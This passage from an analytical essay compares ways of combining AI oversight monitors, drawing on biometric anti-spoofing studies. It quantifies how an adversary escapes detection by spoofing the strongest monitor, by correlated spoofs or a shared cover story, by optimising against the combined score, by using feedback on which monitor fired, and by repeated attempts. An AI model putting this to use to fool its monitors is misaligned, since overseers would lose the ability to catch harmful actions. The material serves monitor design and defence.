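A perfect spoof gives harmful sessions the same scores as harmless ones on the monitor it targets. Spoofing the weak monitor lowers the average harmful total from 10 to 9, while spoofing the strong one lowers it to 1. A monitor contributes its weight times its separation to the gap. Each monitor's weight here equals its separation, so its contribution is the square of its separation, and the strong monitor contributes nine times as much as the weak one.

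The table compares the pair with each monitor used alone, always at a 1% false alarm rate.

| Monitor the adversary spoofs | Pair catches | Strong monitor alone catches | Weak monitor alone catches |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither | 80% | 75% | 9% |
| Weak | 70% | 75% | 1% |
| Strong | 2% | 1% | 9% |
| Both | 1% | 1% | 1% |

When the strong monitor is fooled, the pair catches 2% of harmful sessions, while the weak monitor alone would catch 9%. The spoofed monitor is worse than having no strong monitor because the rule still treats its score as good evidence. The strong monitor's average score for harmless sessions is about 90 times likelier in a harmless session than in a harmful one. The weak monitor's average score for harmful sessions is only 1.65 times likelier in a harmful session than in a harmless one. When a harmful session produces both scores, the rule calculates odds of about 55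 to 1 that they came from a harmless session. An operator who knew about the spoof would ignore the strong monitor and catch 9% again, but an operator has no obvious reason to do so when the spoof succeeds.

The strong monitor can be the better target even when it is much harder to fool. Suppose an attempt to spoof it works 30% of the time, an attempt to spoof the weak one works 90% of the time, and a failed attempt leaves the score unchanged. An adversary then escapes detection about 43% of the time if it targets the strong monitor, about 29% if it targets the weak one, and 20% if it spoofs neither.

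### More monitors, more targets

Adding a matcher also gives the attacker another point of attack. An impostor who has found a good fingerprint on a glass can attack the fingerprint matcher, and one who has only a photograph can attack the face matcher. Rodrigues and colleagues make this argument against the old claim. *Secure Multibiometric Systems* (Marasco, 2010) and *Robust multimodal face and fingerprint fusion in the presence of spoofing attacks* (Wild, Radu and colleagues, 2016) make the same argument.

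How much this choice helps depends on the number of fakes the system will tolerate. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of producing a convincing fake of any particular trait, independently of the others. The attacker's chance of success is then:

| Traits in the system | If one fake is enough | If every trait needs a fake |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 4% |
| 3 | 49% | 0.8% |

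The old claim assumed the case in the last column, where one fake is always enough. In that case, each added trait makes the system easier to break into. Actual systems are rarely that extreme. Even in the simulations by Ling and colleagues, more than half of the impostors with a perfect fake face failed. In the two-monitor example, spoofing only the strong monitor is nearly always enough, but spoofing only the weak one usually isn't.

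### One fake for several monitors

The last column also assumes that the attacker has to succeed separately with each trait. Sometimes a single forgery can cover several traits. A synthetic video of someone talking, for example, could present a false face to one matcher and a false voice to another.

Biggio and colleagues provide the notation for this problem. They give each matcher an attack indicator, which is 0 if the impostor leaves the matcher alone and otherwise records the kind of fake. Their assumption of independent scores applies once these indicators are known, but the indicators themselves may depend on one another. Correlated spoofing means that they do, in the sense that

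P(both monitors spoofed) > P(first spoofed) × P(second spoofed)

A test can't rule out correlated spoofing by finding that the monitors' errors are independent, even when someone attacks the monitors one at a time, because it does not measure how often attackers will spoof two monitors together.

If an adversary spoofs each of two monitors in a share *p* of its attempts, and the indicators have correlation *c*, the chance of a double spoof is

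p² + c × p × (1 − p)

Suppose an attacker has a *p* = 10% chance of fooling each of two monitors. It fools both in 1% of attempts if the monitors' failures are independent, 5.5% if their correlation is 0.5, and 10% if their correlation is 1.

Ling and colleagues built a strong dependence of this kind into one of their fusion rules. They assumed that 1% of impostors use fakes, split equally among those who fake the face, those who fake the fingerprint and those who fake both. Impostors then fake each trait in 0.67% of attempts and both in 0.33%. If the two were independent, impostors would fake both in only 0.004% of attempts, about 75 times less often. The equal shares were a modelling choice, since the researchers had no data on how often impostors combine fakes.

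The effect on detection follows from a formula that Biggio and colleagues give for the overall rate of false acceptances. In the language of monitoring, it is

overall miss rate = sum over all attack patterns of (probability of the pattern × miss rate under that pattern)

Correlated spoofing changes how likely each combination of monitors is to be fooled, but not the miss rate for each combination. How much harm it does depends on whether the ensemble still catches most harmful sessions when one monitor is fooled. Suppose two pairs of monitors, each pair with a 1% false alarm rate, face an adversary that spoofs each monitor in 10% of its attempts. One is the weighted pair from the example above. The other has two monitors with a separation of 4 and raises an alarm if either score is high, so it still catches about 92% of harmful sessions when one monitor is fooled.

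| Pair | Overall miss rate, double spoofs in 1% of attempts | Overall miss rate, double spoofs in 8% of attempts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weighted, separations of 3 and 1 | 29% | 28% |
| Any-alarm, separations of 4 and 4 | 3% | 9% |

The weighted pair does slightly better when the spoofs coincide. Fooling its strong monitor is enough to defeat it, so an adversary gains little by also fooling the weak one in the same attempt. In the any-alarm pair, misses triple when the spoofs coincide, because only a double spoof reliably defeats it. Correlated spoofing is thus most damaging to ensembles that a single spoof does not reliably defeat.

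It also limits what extra monitors can add. Suppose half of all spoofs on any given monitor come from a method that works on every monitor at once, and the other half succeed or fail separately. If each monitor is spoofed in 10% of attempts overall, the chance that the adversary fools all of them is:

| Number of monitors | All spoofs independent | Half from a shared method |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
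| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% |

Each new monitor cuts the attacker's chance of success tenfold if the spoofs are independent, but with the shared method the chance never falls below 5%, because the method also fools the added monitors.

How strongly spoofs of different channels are correlated depends on what the channels have in common. Ross gives voice and lip movement as an example of correlated traits, and a video of a person speaking contains both. Akhtar describes a related risk when one of the channels is a liveness detector, a program that looks for signs that a real person is in front of the camera. A video of the target can include blinking, head movement and changes of expression, so it may fool both the face matcher and a liveness detector that looks for those signs.

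Fingerprints and faces have less in common, since a photograph of someone's face doesn't help an attacker make a fake finger. Wild and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that attackers find it harder to spoof several traits at once, or even to obtain the samples they need. If impostors have time to make only one fake, double spoofs will be rarer than independence predicts, so spoofing one trait will be negatively correlated with spoofing the other.

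An AI agent's reasoning and actions seem to be closely linked, more like a person's voice and lip movements than their face and fingerprint. If an agent presents a harmful change as routine maintenance, that cover story may shape both what it writes and which commands it chooses, so it could mislead a monitor of its reasoning and a monitor of its actions together.

### Combined systems against single ones

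An operator may still be better off with several monitors than with one. Hariri and Shokouhi (2011), in *Possibility of spoof attack against robustness of multibiometric authentication systems*, compared combined and single biometric systems under simulated attacks that ranged from ordinary impostor scores to completely spoofed ones. They combined scores with sum, product and Bayes rules. Spoofing made the combined systems considerably more vulnerable, but they were still generally more robust than single matchers, with some exceptions. They also propose ways to select and organise traits and matchers so that the combination is worth using.

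In the two-monitor example, the pair catches more than the fooled monitor would alone and less than the other monitor would alone, whichever one the adversary fools.

An operator who knew which monitor would resist attack could use that one alone. Operators usually don't know this, so they use a pair to guard against relying on the wrong one. The pair in the example gives poor protection because nearly all the evidence comes from one monitor. Replacing the weak monitor with a second strong one, also with a separation of 3, makes a large difference. The pair then catches 97% of harmful sessions when nobody spoofs, and 42% when an adversary fools one of them. The other monitor would catch 75% on its own, so summing the scores loses almost half of what it could have caught.

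## Which way of combining scores holds up best when some monitors are fooled?

Two equally strong monitors, each with a separation of 3, caught 97% of harmful sessions under the sum rule, but only 42% when an adversary fooled one of them. At the same 1% false alarm rate, the any-alarm rule would catch 89% with neither monitor fooled and 67% with one fooled. The any-alarm rule is therefore better than the sum only against an adversary that often fools one monitor.

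The best combining rule also depends on which monitor the adversary fools and how convincing its spoofs are. Biometrics researchers have compared rules on both counts using real spoofs, but not against attackers who optimise against the combined score.

### How convincing are real fakes?

Most of the experiments with one faked trait assumed that the fakes were perfect. In *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks*, Biggio, Akhtar and colleagues (2012) tested this assumption using faces and fingerprints that had actually been faked, and found that it sometimes made the danger look much greater than it was.

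Akhtar reports experiments of this kind in which the fake fingers were cast from moulds that their owners had helped to make, and the fake faces were photographs. The table shows how many impostors using these fakes the likelihood-ratio rule let in when its threshold admitted 1% of ordinary impostors.

| What the impostor fakes | With the real fake | If the fake were perfect |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fingerprint, in latex | 65% | 95% |
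| Fingerprint, in silicone | 21% | 97% |
| Face, from a photograph taken in the system's own setting | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Face, from a personal photograph | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Fake faces made little difference here because the fingerprint matcher was much more accurate and largely determined the verdict. The assumption of perfect fakes was badly wrong for fingerprints, and the size of the error depended on the material.

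In their later meta-analysis, Biggio and colleagues replaced this assumption with the mixture model described earlier. For each attempt, the model draws a genuine score, an impostor score and an attack strength α. The values of α follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions for numbers between 0 and 1, which the researchers describe by its mean and standard deviation. The mean comes directly from the average scores:

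mean of α = (average fake score − average impostor score) / (average genuine score − average impostor score)

If impostors score 0.1 on average, genuine users 0.9 and fakes 0.42, the mean strength α is (0.42 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4. A similar formula gives the standard deviation of α from the variances of the scores. Biggio and colleagues fitted the model to nine collections of fakes, which fell into six groups.

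| Kind of fake | Mean strength | Standard deviation | Chance that strength exceeds 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fingerprints in alginate, and an early silicone set | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.3% |
| Fingerprints in gelatin | 0.23 | 0.20 | 12% |
| Fingerprints in latex, and a later silicone set | 0.40 | 0.26 | 36% |
| Faces from personal photographs, and 3D masks | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.01% |
| Faces from printed photographs | 0.78 | 0.19 | 90% |
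| Faces from photographs taken in the system's own setting | 0.91 | 0.11 | 99% |

Latex fingers and personal photographs have almost the same mean strength but very different chances of success. Suppose a matcher accepts scores above 0.5, impostors always score 0.1 and genuine users always score 0.9. A fake then needs a strength above 0.5 to pass. About 36% of latex fingers would pass, compared with one personal photograph in 10,000. If an impostor made five latex fingers of independently varying quality, there would be an 89% chance that at least one would pass. Testers therefore need the whole range of results for a kind of spoof to judge how dangerous it is.

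Akhtar had used an earlier version of the model that gave every fake of one kind the same strength. In a separate test with silicone fingerprints, the best fit was a strength of 0.05, which predicted that 78% of impostors would get in, when 60% actually did. The assumption of perfect fakes predicted almost 100%, so even the simpler model was considerably more accurate.

Biggio and colleagues also found that fakes made the same way had similar strengths across different sensors, matchers and groups of people. A designer can therefore estimate how well a new system would resist fake latex fingers without making any.

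### Ten rules against new fakes

Biggio and colleagues then compared ten fusion rules on fakes they had not used to fit the model. The fingerprints came from 50 people, with fakes made from materials such as gelatin, silicone and modelling dough. The faces came from another 50 people, with fakes that included warped photographs, photographs with holes cut for the eyes, and videos on a mobile device. The researchers again paired faces and fingers into virtual users, using 40% of these users to set up the rules and 60% to test them. They averaged the results over 25 runs with different pairings and splits.

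Every rule had to reject 2% of genuine users, which corresponds to a 2% false alarm rate for AI monitors. Three of the rules in the table below make explicit assumptions about fakes:

- The extended likelihood ratio, which Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju introduced in 2009, assumes that some impostors use perfect fakes.
- The fitted likelihood ratio uses the same formula, but takes the strength of the fakes from the strongest fingerprint and face groups in the meta-analysis.
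- The trained classifier is a support vector machine, a program that learns a boundary between two groups of examples. Biggio and colleagues trained it on genuine users and on a mixture of ordinary impostors and simulated fakes from those same two groups.

The table gives the share of impostors who got in, with the standard deviation across runs after the ± sign.

| Rule | No fakes | Fake fingerprint | Fake face |
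|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sum | 0.0% | 23.2% ± 14.4 | 15.3% ± 14.0 |
| Product | 0.0% | 23.4% ± 15.9 | 4.9% ± 6.9 |
| Minimum (any-alarm) | 3.8% | 53.5% ± 25.6 | 9.3% ± 13.8 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.0% | 37.8% ± 21.6 | 3.1% ± 4.6 |
| Extended likelihood ratio | 0.4% | 49.8% ± 28.3 | 4.0% ± 7.4 |
| Fitted likelihood ratio | 0.1% | 31.9% ± 26.5 | 3.3% ± 7.4 |
| Trained classifier | 0.0% | 17.9% ± 12.2 | 19.1% ± 29.5 |

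No rule was best against both kinds of fake. The likelihood ratio let in the fewest impostors with fake faces but more than a third of those with fake fingerprints. The trained classifier did best against fake fingerprints and worst against fake faces.

The standard deviations are large, so small differences mean little. The sum and the trained classifier differ by about 5 points on fake fingerprints, less than half the standard deviation of either. The trained classifier's 19.1% for fake faces must come from some runs with very high rates and many with low ones, because a rate can't fall below zero. The 25 runs also reused the same people and fakes, so they are not independent tests.

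The two modified likelihood ratios differ only in how strong they assume fakes to be. The one that assumes perfect fakes let in 50% of impostors with fake fingerprints, compared with 32% for the other. It also did worse than the ordinary likelihood ratio, which ignores fakes. This is probably because real fakes often get middling scores, and the rule treats such scores as rare by assuming that every impostor is either ordinary or a perfect forger. Akhtar also found that the extended rule brought almost no benefit against real fakes. Rodrigues and colleagues had reported better results for their spoof-aware rules, but in simulations with perfect fakes. Akhtar left out the information about sample quality that the original rule can use, which may explain part of the difference.

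Even the trained classifier had learned from simulated fake faces that were stronger than the real fakes in the test, with a mean strength of 0.91 compared with 0.33. A support vector machine trained without fakes let in 42.0% of impostors with fake fingerprints and 5.5% of those with fake faces, so training on simulated fakes helped against one attack and hurt against the other. The classifier trained with fakes was the best of the ten rules on both traits when tested against simulated fakes of the strengths it had trained on.

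The product rule, which multiplies the match scores, did surprisingly well for such a simple formula. It penalises uneven pairs. The visitor who scored 0.9 on the face and 0.3 on the fingerprint has the same sum as someone who scored 0.6 on both, but a product of only 0.27 compared with 0.36. Biggio and colleagues explain that rules like this one draw a boundary around the genuine users rather than around the ordinary impostors, so they can also exclude impostors with unfamiliar combinations of scores. They add that this works only when the scores have a suitable distribution, and that a tighter boundary around genuine users generally lets in more ordinary impostors for the same rate of false rejections.

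### Weighting attacks by how likely they are

To choose one rule, a designer has to decide how much each kind of attack matters. Biggio and colleagues use the global false acceptance rate, which is the biometric form of the overall miss rate given earlier. Here it could be called the global error. In their example, half of all impostors use no fake, a quarter fake the fingerprint and a quarter fake the face:

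global error = ½ × rate with no fakes + ¼ × rate with fake fingerprints + ¼ × rate with fake faces

The sum rule has a global error of ¼ × 23.2% + ¼ × 15.3%, or 9.6%. The product rule has the lowest global error, at 7.1%, and the minimum rule has the highest, at 17.6%.

The ranking of the rules depends on these weights, which are a judgement about attackers. In the next table, half the impostors still use fakes, but what they fake changes.

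| Rule | All fakes are fingerprints | Equal shares | All fakes are faces |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sum | 12% | 10% | 8% |
| Product | 12% | 7% | 2% |
| Minimum (any-alarm) | 29% | 18% | 7% |
| Likelihood ratio | 19% | 10% | 2% |
| Fitted likelihood ratio | 16% | 9% | 2% |
| Trained classifier | 9% | 9% | 10% |

If attackers can fake only faces, the likelihood ratio works very well and the trained classifier works poorly. But an adaptive adversary would fake whichever trait works better against the rule in use. If every impostor did so, the trained classifier would let in 19% of them, the sum and the product about 23% each, the likelihood ratio 38% and the minimum 54%. The results vary enough between runs that the order of the first three is uncertain.

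Akhtar found an even sharper reversal in a comparison of eight rules. With thresholds set to admit 1% of ordinary impostors, the likelihood ratio admitted 2.3% of impostors with a fake face, while the sum admitted 23.5%. With a fake fingerprint, the likelihood ratio admitted 60% and the sum admitted 1.2%. The scales of the scores probably explain much of this. Fake fingerprints scored between roughly 0.49 and 0.53, while fake faces scored anywhere from about 0.5 to 1. An unweighted sum therefore depends mostly on the face score, and a fake fingerprint hardly changes it. The likelihood ratio relied instead on the fingerprint matcher, which was more accurate. An unweighted sum gives monitors equal influence only if their scores vary by similar amounts.

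Designers may be able to predict how the combining rules will rank in robustness even when they cannot predict the error rates. Akhtar simulated fakes of every strength from 0 to 1. For fake fingerprints, the predicted ranking was the same at every strength and matched the ranking under real attacks. For fake faces, it changed once, at 0.5. A rule that treats the scores as independent probabilities was the most robust below 0.5, and the extended likelihood ratio was the most robust above it. Weighted sums and weighted products ranked fairly high at all strengths, and Akhtar suggests them for designers who don't know how good the fakes will be.

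### Why the strict rule let in so many impostors

The minimum rule let in more than half of the impostors with fake fingerprints, even though it admits a person only if every matcher accepts. It was also the only one of the ten rules to admit more than 1% of impostors without fakes.

Biggio and colleagues point to the limit on false rejections. False rejections add up when a user has to pass every check, so the designer has to lower each check's threshold to keep the total at 2%. This also makes each check easier for impostors to pass.

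This problem is worse because the minimum rule compares the lower of the two scores with a single threshold, which applies to both matchers even if their scores mean different things. Suppose genuine fingerprints sometimes score as low as 0.2, while ordinary impostors often score 0.3 on the face matcher. A threshold low enough for the genuine fingerprints would let many impostors past the face matcher. The fingerprint matcher would then provide nearly all the protection, and a fake finger would defeat it.

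Operators of AI monitors can avoid a badly matched threshold by giving each monitor its own share of the false alarm budget. The pair of monitors with separations of 3 and 1 shows how much that helps. If each monitor may flag 0.5% of harmless sessions, the ensemble's false alarm rate is about 1%, and each monitor's threshold is 2.58 standard deviations above its average harmless score. The strong monitor then catches 66% of harmful sessions and the weak one 6%. The share that at least one of them catches is

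1 − (1 − 0.66) × (1 − 0.06) = 68%

The table compares this with the optimal weighting from the previous section.

| Monitor the adversary fools | Optimal weighting catches | Any-alarm rule catches |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neither | 80% | 68% |
| Weak | 70% | 67% |
| Strong | 2% | 6% |
| Both | 1% | 1% |

The any-alarm rule's miss rate is 12 points higher when the adversary doesn't spoof and only 4 points lower when it fools the strong monitor. The rule therefore has the lower overall miss rate only if the adversary fools the strong monitor in more than about three quarters of its attempts. Dividing the false alarm budget differently can't change this much, because the weak monitor would catch only 9% of attempts even with the whole budget.

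With two strong monitors, the any-alarm rule beats the sum once more than about a quarter of the adversary's attempts fool one of them. The other monitor can still catch most harmful sessions alone, and the fooled monitor's low score can't cancel its alarm. The minimum rule's poor result in the biometric test therefore doesn't show that any-alarm rules are bad in general. Any-alarm rules need a separate threshold for each monitor, and each monitor has to be good enough to work alone within its share of the budget.

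### Taking the median

Taking the median, the middle score when the scores are in order, is another way to limit the influence of one fooled monitor. If an impostor has match scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9, the one faked score raises the average to 0.3, but the median is still 0.2.

Wild and colleagues tested this idea on systems that check four fingerprints and a face. They built 85 virtual people from separate collections of fingerprints and faces, then replaced between zero and five of an impostor's samples with fakes, chosen at random. They measured the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the share of genuine users rejected equals the share of impostors accepted.

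| Rule | No fakes | 1 fake | 2 fakes | 3 fakes | 4 fakes | 5 fakes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sum | 0% | 2.32% | 5.71% | 7.52% | 10.38% | 12.24% |
| Median | 0.42% | 0.87% | 1.20% | 3.91% | 6.74% | 10.03% |
| Median filtering | 0% | 1.03% | 2.04% | 3.50% | 6.23% | 9.53% |
| Median filtering with liveness scores | 0.47% | 0.81% | 1.16% | 1.39% | 1.71% | 1.81% |

The median's error rate stayed close to 1% with one or two fakes, but more than tripled with a third, which made fakes the majority. With no fakes, the median was slightly less accurate than the sum, which made no errors. Wild and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of people in the test.

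Median filtering, a compromise between the two rules, averages only the scores within a set distance of the median. A very small distance leaves only the median, and an unlimited one gives the ordinary average. The version in the table uses half a standard deviation. It matched the sum's perfect result with no fakes and had less than half the sum's error rate with one or two.

The last row of the table adds liveness scores, which estimate whether each sample comes from a living person. Each sample becomes a point with two coordinates, its match score and its liveness score. The system finds the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all five samples, and averages the samples close enough to it. A trained boundary then separates genuine users from impostors. When all five samples were fake, the error rate was 1.81%, compared with 10.03% for the plain median. The improvement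 must come from the liveness scores, because a median can't produce it when every sample is fake.

Wild and colleagues also tried an any-alarm rule, rejecting anyone who had at least one sample flagged as fake by a liveness detector. The equal error rate rose to about 22%, because the detectors were right only about 85% of the time and their false alarms added up over five samples. Combining the same detectors' scores with the match scores worked far better.

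These error rates probably understate the damage from an unexpected attack. Each equal error rate uses a threshold chosen for that attack, so the threshold for two fakes differs from the threshold for none. An operator has to set a threshold in advance, usually without knowing how many samples an attacker will fake. Because the threshold changes, the figures are not comparable with those of Biggio and colleagues, who kept it fixed.

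The error rate also depended on which sample was fake. Under the sum rule, the equal error rate was 7.33% with one fake face and 1.19% with one fake fingerprint. Wild and colleagues warn that the median's performance also depends heavily on how the system puts scores from different matchers on a common scale. If face scores usually lie between 0.6 and 0.9 and fingerprint scores between 0 and 0.4, the median of four fingerprint scores and a face score is always a fingerprint score, and the face score can only affect which one.

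### When would a median protect AI monitors?

*RoPoLL* (2026) applies the same statistics to panels of language models that grade other models' answers. It proposes combining their scores with the geometric median instead of the average that an earlier panel method used. The proposal relies on the geometric median's breakdown point of one half, which means that a minority of corrupt judges cannot move the result arbitrarily far from the other judges' scores. With an average, a single corrupt judge can do so if its scores have no limit.

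Taking the median limits the influence of fooled monitors but doesn't remove it. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a method for scoring the harm in medical advice from AI, takes the median of five AI jurors' scores. If an adversary fools two of the jurors, the verdict can be as low as the lowest score from a reliable juror. Suppose the three reliable jurors give danger scores of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, and the adversary gets the other two to give 0. The median of the reliable scores is 0.6, but the median of all five is 0.2. According to the paper, two unreliable jurors cannot corrupt the verdict, which will equal the median of the three reliable ones. This is true if one unreliable juror scores too high and the other too low, but an adversary would push both the same way.

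A calculation with five independent monitors shows when this limited protection is worth having. Each monitor has a separation of 2, and the ensemble has a 1% false alarm rate. In the first case, a fooled monitor gives the scores it would give to a harmless session. In the second, it gives a score so low that the session looks far more harmless than any real one.

| Monitors fooled | Sum, ordinary harmless scores | Median, ordinary harmless scores | Sum, extremely low scores | Median, extremely low scores |
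|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 98% | 92% | 98% | 92% |
| 1 | 89% | 80% | 0% | 78% |
| 2 | 64% | 55% | 0% | 46% |
| 3 | 30% | 18% | 0% | 0% |

When the fooled monitors give ordinary harmless scores, the sum catches more than the median every time, because it uses more of the information from the other monitors. The median is much better when a fooled monitor can give an extreme score. This helps explain why the median did well in the experiment by Wild and colleagues, where the scores of ordinary impostors varied so little that a good fake stood out sharply from an impostor's other samples.

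How low an attacker can push a monitor's score depends partly on the scale. If a monitor scores danger from 0 to 1 and gives most harmless sessions about 0.1, a spoofed score cannot be much lower than that. A rule that adds up log likelihood ratios may have no such limit, so one very low score could outweigh all the others. An operator who wants to keep the sum could cap how much any single score can lower it.

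A median needs at least three monitors to withstand one being fooled, and five to withstand two. With only two monitors, the median is the same as the average. The median protects only while fooled monitors are in the minority, which is less likely when the same deception tends to work on several of them. If one cover story convinces three monitors out of five, the median will be one of those three monitors' scores.

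The median can also fail when no monitor is fooled. In the example of the coding agent that deleted a test, the danger scores were 0.3 for its actions, 0.9 for its reasoning and 0.2 for its activations. The median is 0.3, so a threshold of 0.5 would produce no alarm, although the reasoning monitor had detected the problem. The median limits the influence of a lone outlying score, whether that monitor was fooled or was the only one to detect the harm. If only one of the five monitors in the calculation could detect a certain kind of harm, and always did, the median would raise an alarm in about 6% of the sessions with that harm, while the any-alarm rule would catch them all.

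## What happens when the adversary optimises against the combined verdict?

The most demanding adversary treats the whole ensemble as one function to optimise against, rather than picking one monitor to fool. Suppose three monitors give a harmful act danger scores of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, for a total of 1.8, and the sum rule raises an alarm above 1.5. The adversary could escape by cutting the first score to 0.4, or by lowering each score by 0.1, in which case no single monitor is badly wrong. A median rule that raises an alarm above 0.5 would also fail, since the same 0.1 reductions lower the median from 0.6 to 0.5.

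### A face and iris system that always fell

Gomez-Barrero, Galbally and colleagues (2013), in *Multimodal Biometric Fusion*, measured this kind of attack on a biometric system that checks a face and an iris. They had images of 210 people, of whom 170 held accounts and 40 served as ordinary impostors. The attack sent made-up face and iris data straight to the matching software and kept adjusting the data to raise the combined score.

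The researchers tested four fusion rules, each at thresholds that admitted 0.1%, 0.05% or 0.01% of ordinary impostors. The attack broke into all 170 accounts under every rule at every threshold. The table shows the average number of comparisons the attack needed per account and each rule's equal error rate without an attack.

| Rule | Equal error rate | Comparisons at 0.1% | At 0.05% | At 0.01% |
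|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Minimum (any-alarm) | 5.41% | 4,300 | 4,900 | 5,700 |
| Sum | 0.83% | 5,200 | 5,500 | 7,300 |
| Product | 0.91% | 5,200 | 5,600 | 7,300 |
| Maximum (all-alarm) | 1.17% | 7,600 | 8,300 | 9,800 |

The choice of rule changed the effort the attack required by less than a factor of two and did not change its outcome. The most accurate rule was not the most resistant, and Gomez-Barrero and colleagues suggest the maximum rule where resistance to such attacks matters more than accuracy. The minimum rule was the least accurate and the least resistant, though its quick defeat may be partly due to this particular attack. Under that rule, the search for better iris data soon stalled and the attack turned to the face data, which takes far fewer comparisons to improve.

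Under the minimum, sum and product rules, the attack did not break into any account until it had worked on both traits. The old belief that an intruder must deal with every trait was therefore correct here, but this requirement did not protect any of the accounts. Gomez-Barrero and colleagues did not attack either matcher alone in this experiment, so it doesn't show how much effort the second trait added for the attacker.

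Tightening the threshold slowed the optimising attack less than it reduced the false acceptance rate. An attacker who tried other people's faces and irises would need roughly 1,000 attempts at the loosest threshold and 10,000 at the strictest, if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. The optimising attack needed only 29% to 41% more attempts after the same tightening. At the loosest threshold, trying other people's data would have been quicker than optimising, for an attacker who had enough of it. The strictest threshold is also imprecise. Its false acceptance rate of 0.01% corresponds to about three of 27,200 comparisons, if the researchers compared all 160 impostor images with all 170 accounts.

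### What feedback is worth

In an AI monitoring system, each failed comparison would raise an alarm. The attack therefore relied on thousands of alarms having no consequences, and on the attacker seeing a numerical score every time. With a score, the attacker can tell whether a small change helped, even when the attempt fails.

Coarser scores remove some of that information. If a system reports scores in steps of 0.1, then 0.41 and 0.43 both appear as 0.4, and the attacker cannot tell that the second attempt was better. The companion paper by Gomez-Barrero and colleagues, *Efficient software attack to multimodal biometric systems* (2014), tested this countermeasure, called score quantization. Quantization cancelled the effect of the attack "under certain scenarios". In those cases, the made-up data that would open an account still existed, but the attack could no longer find it, though a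 different search method might.

An adversary can make progress from yes-or-no verdicts alone, and can progress faster if it also learns which monitor flagged it. If three monitors examine separate parts of its behaviour and each lets through one variant in 100, an adversary that sees only the combined verdict needs a million attempts on average to find a combination that passes. If it learns which monitor flagged it, it can solve the three parts one at a time, in about 300 attempts. The reduction is smaller when a change that gets past one monitor triggers another.

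McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, found that feedback on which stage had refused a request helped an attacker get past the safeguards around a chatbot. One classifier screened users' requests and another screened the chatbot's answers. On a set of unambiguously harmful requests, the strongest standard attack they tried never succeeded, while an attack that used yes-or-no feedback and could tell which stage had refused succeeded on 71%. The test favoured the defenders, because the safeguards were allowed to refuse 15% of harmless requests, a rate the researchers call impractically high for most uses.

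McKenzie and colleagues also tried an attack with no feedback from the target. They developed it on a similar set of safeguards to which they had full access, and it succeeded on 33% of the requests. Hiding the verdict is therefore not enough when an attacker can practise on similar safeguards. The difference between 71% and 33% is only a rough measure of the value of feedback, because the attackers had different kinds of access in the two cases. An AI agent may be able to practise in this way if developers built its monitor from the same model. During training, a system can even receive numerical feedback directly from its monitors.

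### Repeated attempts

An adversary can benefit from trying again even if it learns nothing, because its chance of escaping detection at least once grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of escaping, that overall chance is 10% for ten attempts, 63% for 100 and over 99% for 500. To keep it below 1% over 100 attempts, the ensemble would have to miss only about one attempt in 10,000.

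Test results therefore depend on the number of tries. The strongest standard attack that McKenzie and colleagues used made forty attempts at each request and counted as successful if any of them worked. If each attempt had a 1% chance of beating the safeguards, the attack would succeed on about a third of requests.

The calculation assumes that alarms have no consequences. If the operator shuts the adversary down at its first alarm, the adversary gets past the monitors only if its first attempt works, which has a 1% chance. If the operator waits for the third alarm, the chance that an attempt gets past the monitors before then is about 3%. However, a harmless agent with a 5% false alarm rate per session would reach its third alarm after 60 sessions on average, so the operator needs to investigate alarms rather than just count them.

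The attempts may not be independent. If a monitor always gives the same act the same score, an adversary gains nothing by repeating it, so 63% would be too high. An adversary that learns from each failure improves its chances with each attempt, in which case 63% would be too low.

### Three combined defences for image classifiers

Much of the early evidence on adaptive attacks against ensembles comes from image recognition. An adversarial example is an image with small changes that make a classifier mislabel it. By 2017, researchers had proposed many defences against adversarial examples and had shown many of them to be ineffective. He, Wei and colleagues asked in *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) whether several weak defences could add up to a strong one. They tested three combinations:

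- Feature squeezing simplifies an image by reducing its range of colours and by smoothing neighbouring pixels. It flags the image if the classifier's answers for the different versions disagree too much.
- The specialist ensemble consists of one general classifier for handwritten digits and 20 specialists, each trained on only some of the ten digits. Its confidence drops when the relevant classifiers disagree.
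- The last combination joins three detectors that their inventors had not designed to work together. It uses an any-alarm rule.

He and colleagues assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier and the defences. They drew 100 images from each test set and left out those the classifier already got wrong. They measured the attacker's difficulty by distortion, the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixels, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

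The attack defeated all three combinations. The table gives the average distortion it used.

| Defence | Images | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Feature squeezing | Handwritten digits | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | Colour photographs | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Specialist ensemble | Handwritten digits | 3.65 | 3.87 |
| Three detectors | Colour photographs | 0.11 | 0.18 |

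Feature squeezing more than tripled the distortion the attack needed for digits, but most of the increase came from colour reduction, which alone required a distortion of 3.86. Smoothing alone hardly made the attack harder. For photographs, the combination required less distortion than the 0.95 used against colour reduction alone. A second check should not make an attack easier, so the attack on colour reduction alone probably missed better solutions. Every figure in the table may likewise be higher than a better attack would need.

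To find out why the three detectors did so badly together, He and colleagues built adversarial examples against one detector at a time and tried them on the other two. Examples that fooled one of the two better detectors fooled the other 43% or 51% of the time, depending on which one they were built against, and fooled the weakest detector more than 90% of the time. They suggest this overlap is one reason the combination added so little.

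Overlap in what the detectors miss can't fully explain the ensemble's failure, because around half of the images that fooled one of the two good detectors would have set off the other. A test that attacked the detectors separately would therefore have made the combination look useful. When He and colleagues attacked all three detectors together, they found images that passed every one, with changes that were still imperceptible.

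### Can many diverse defences do better?

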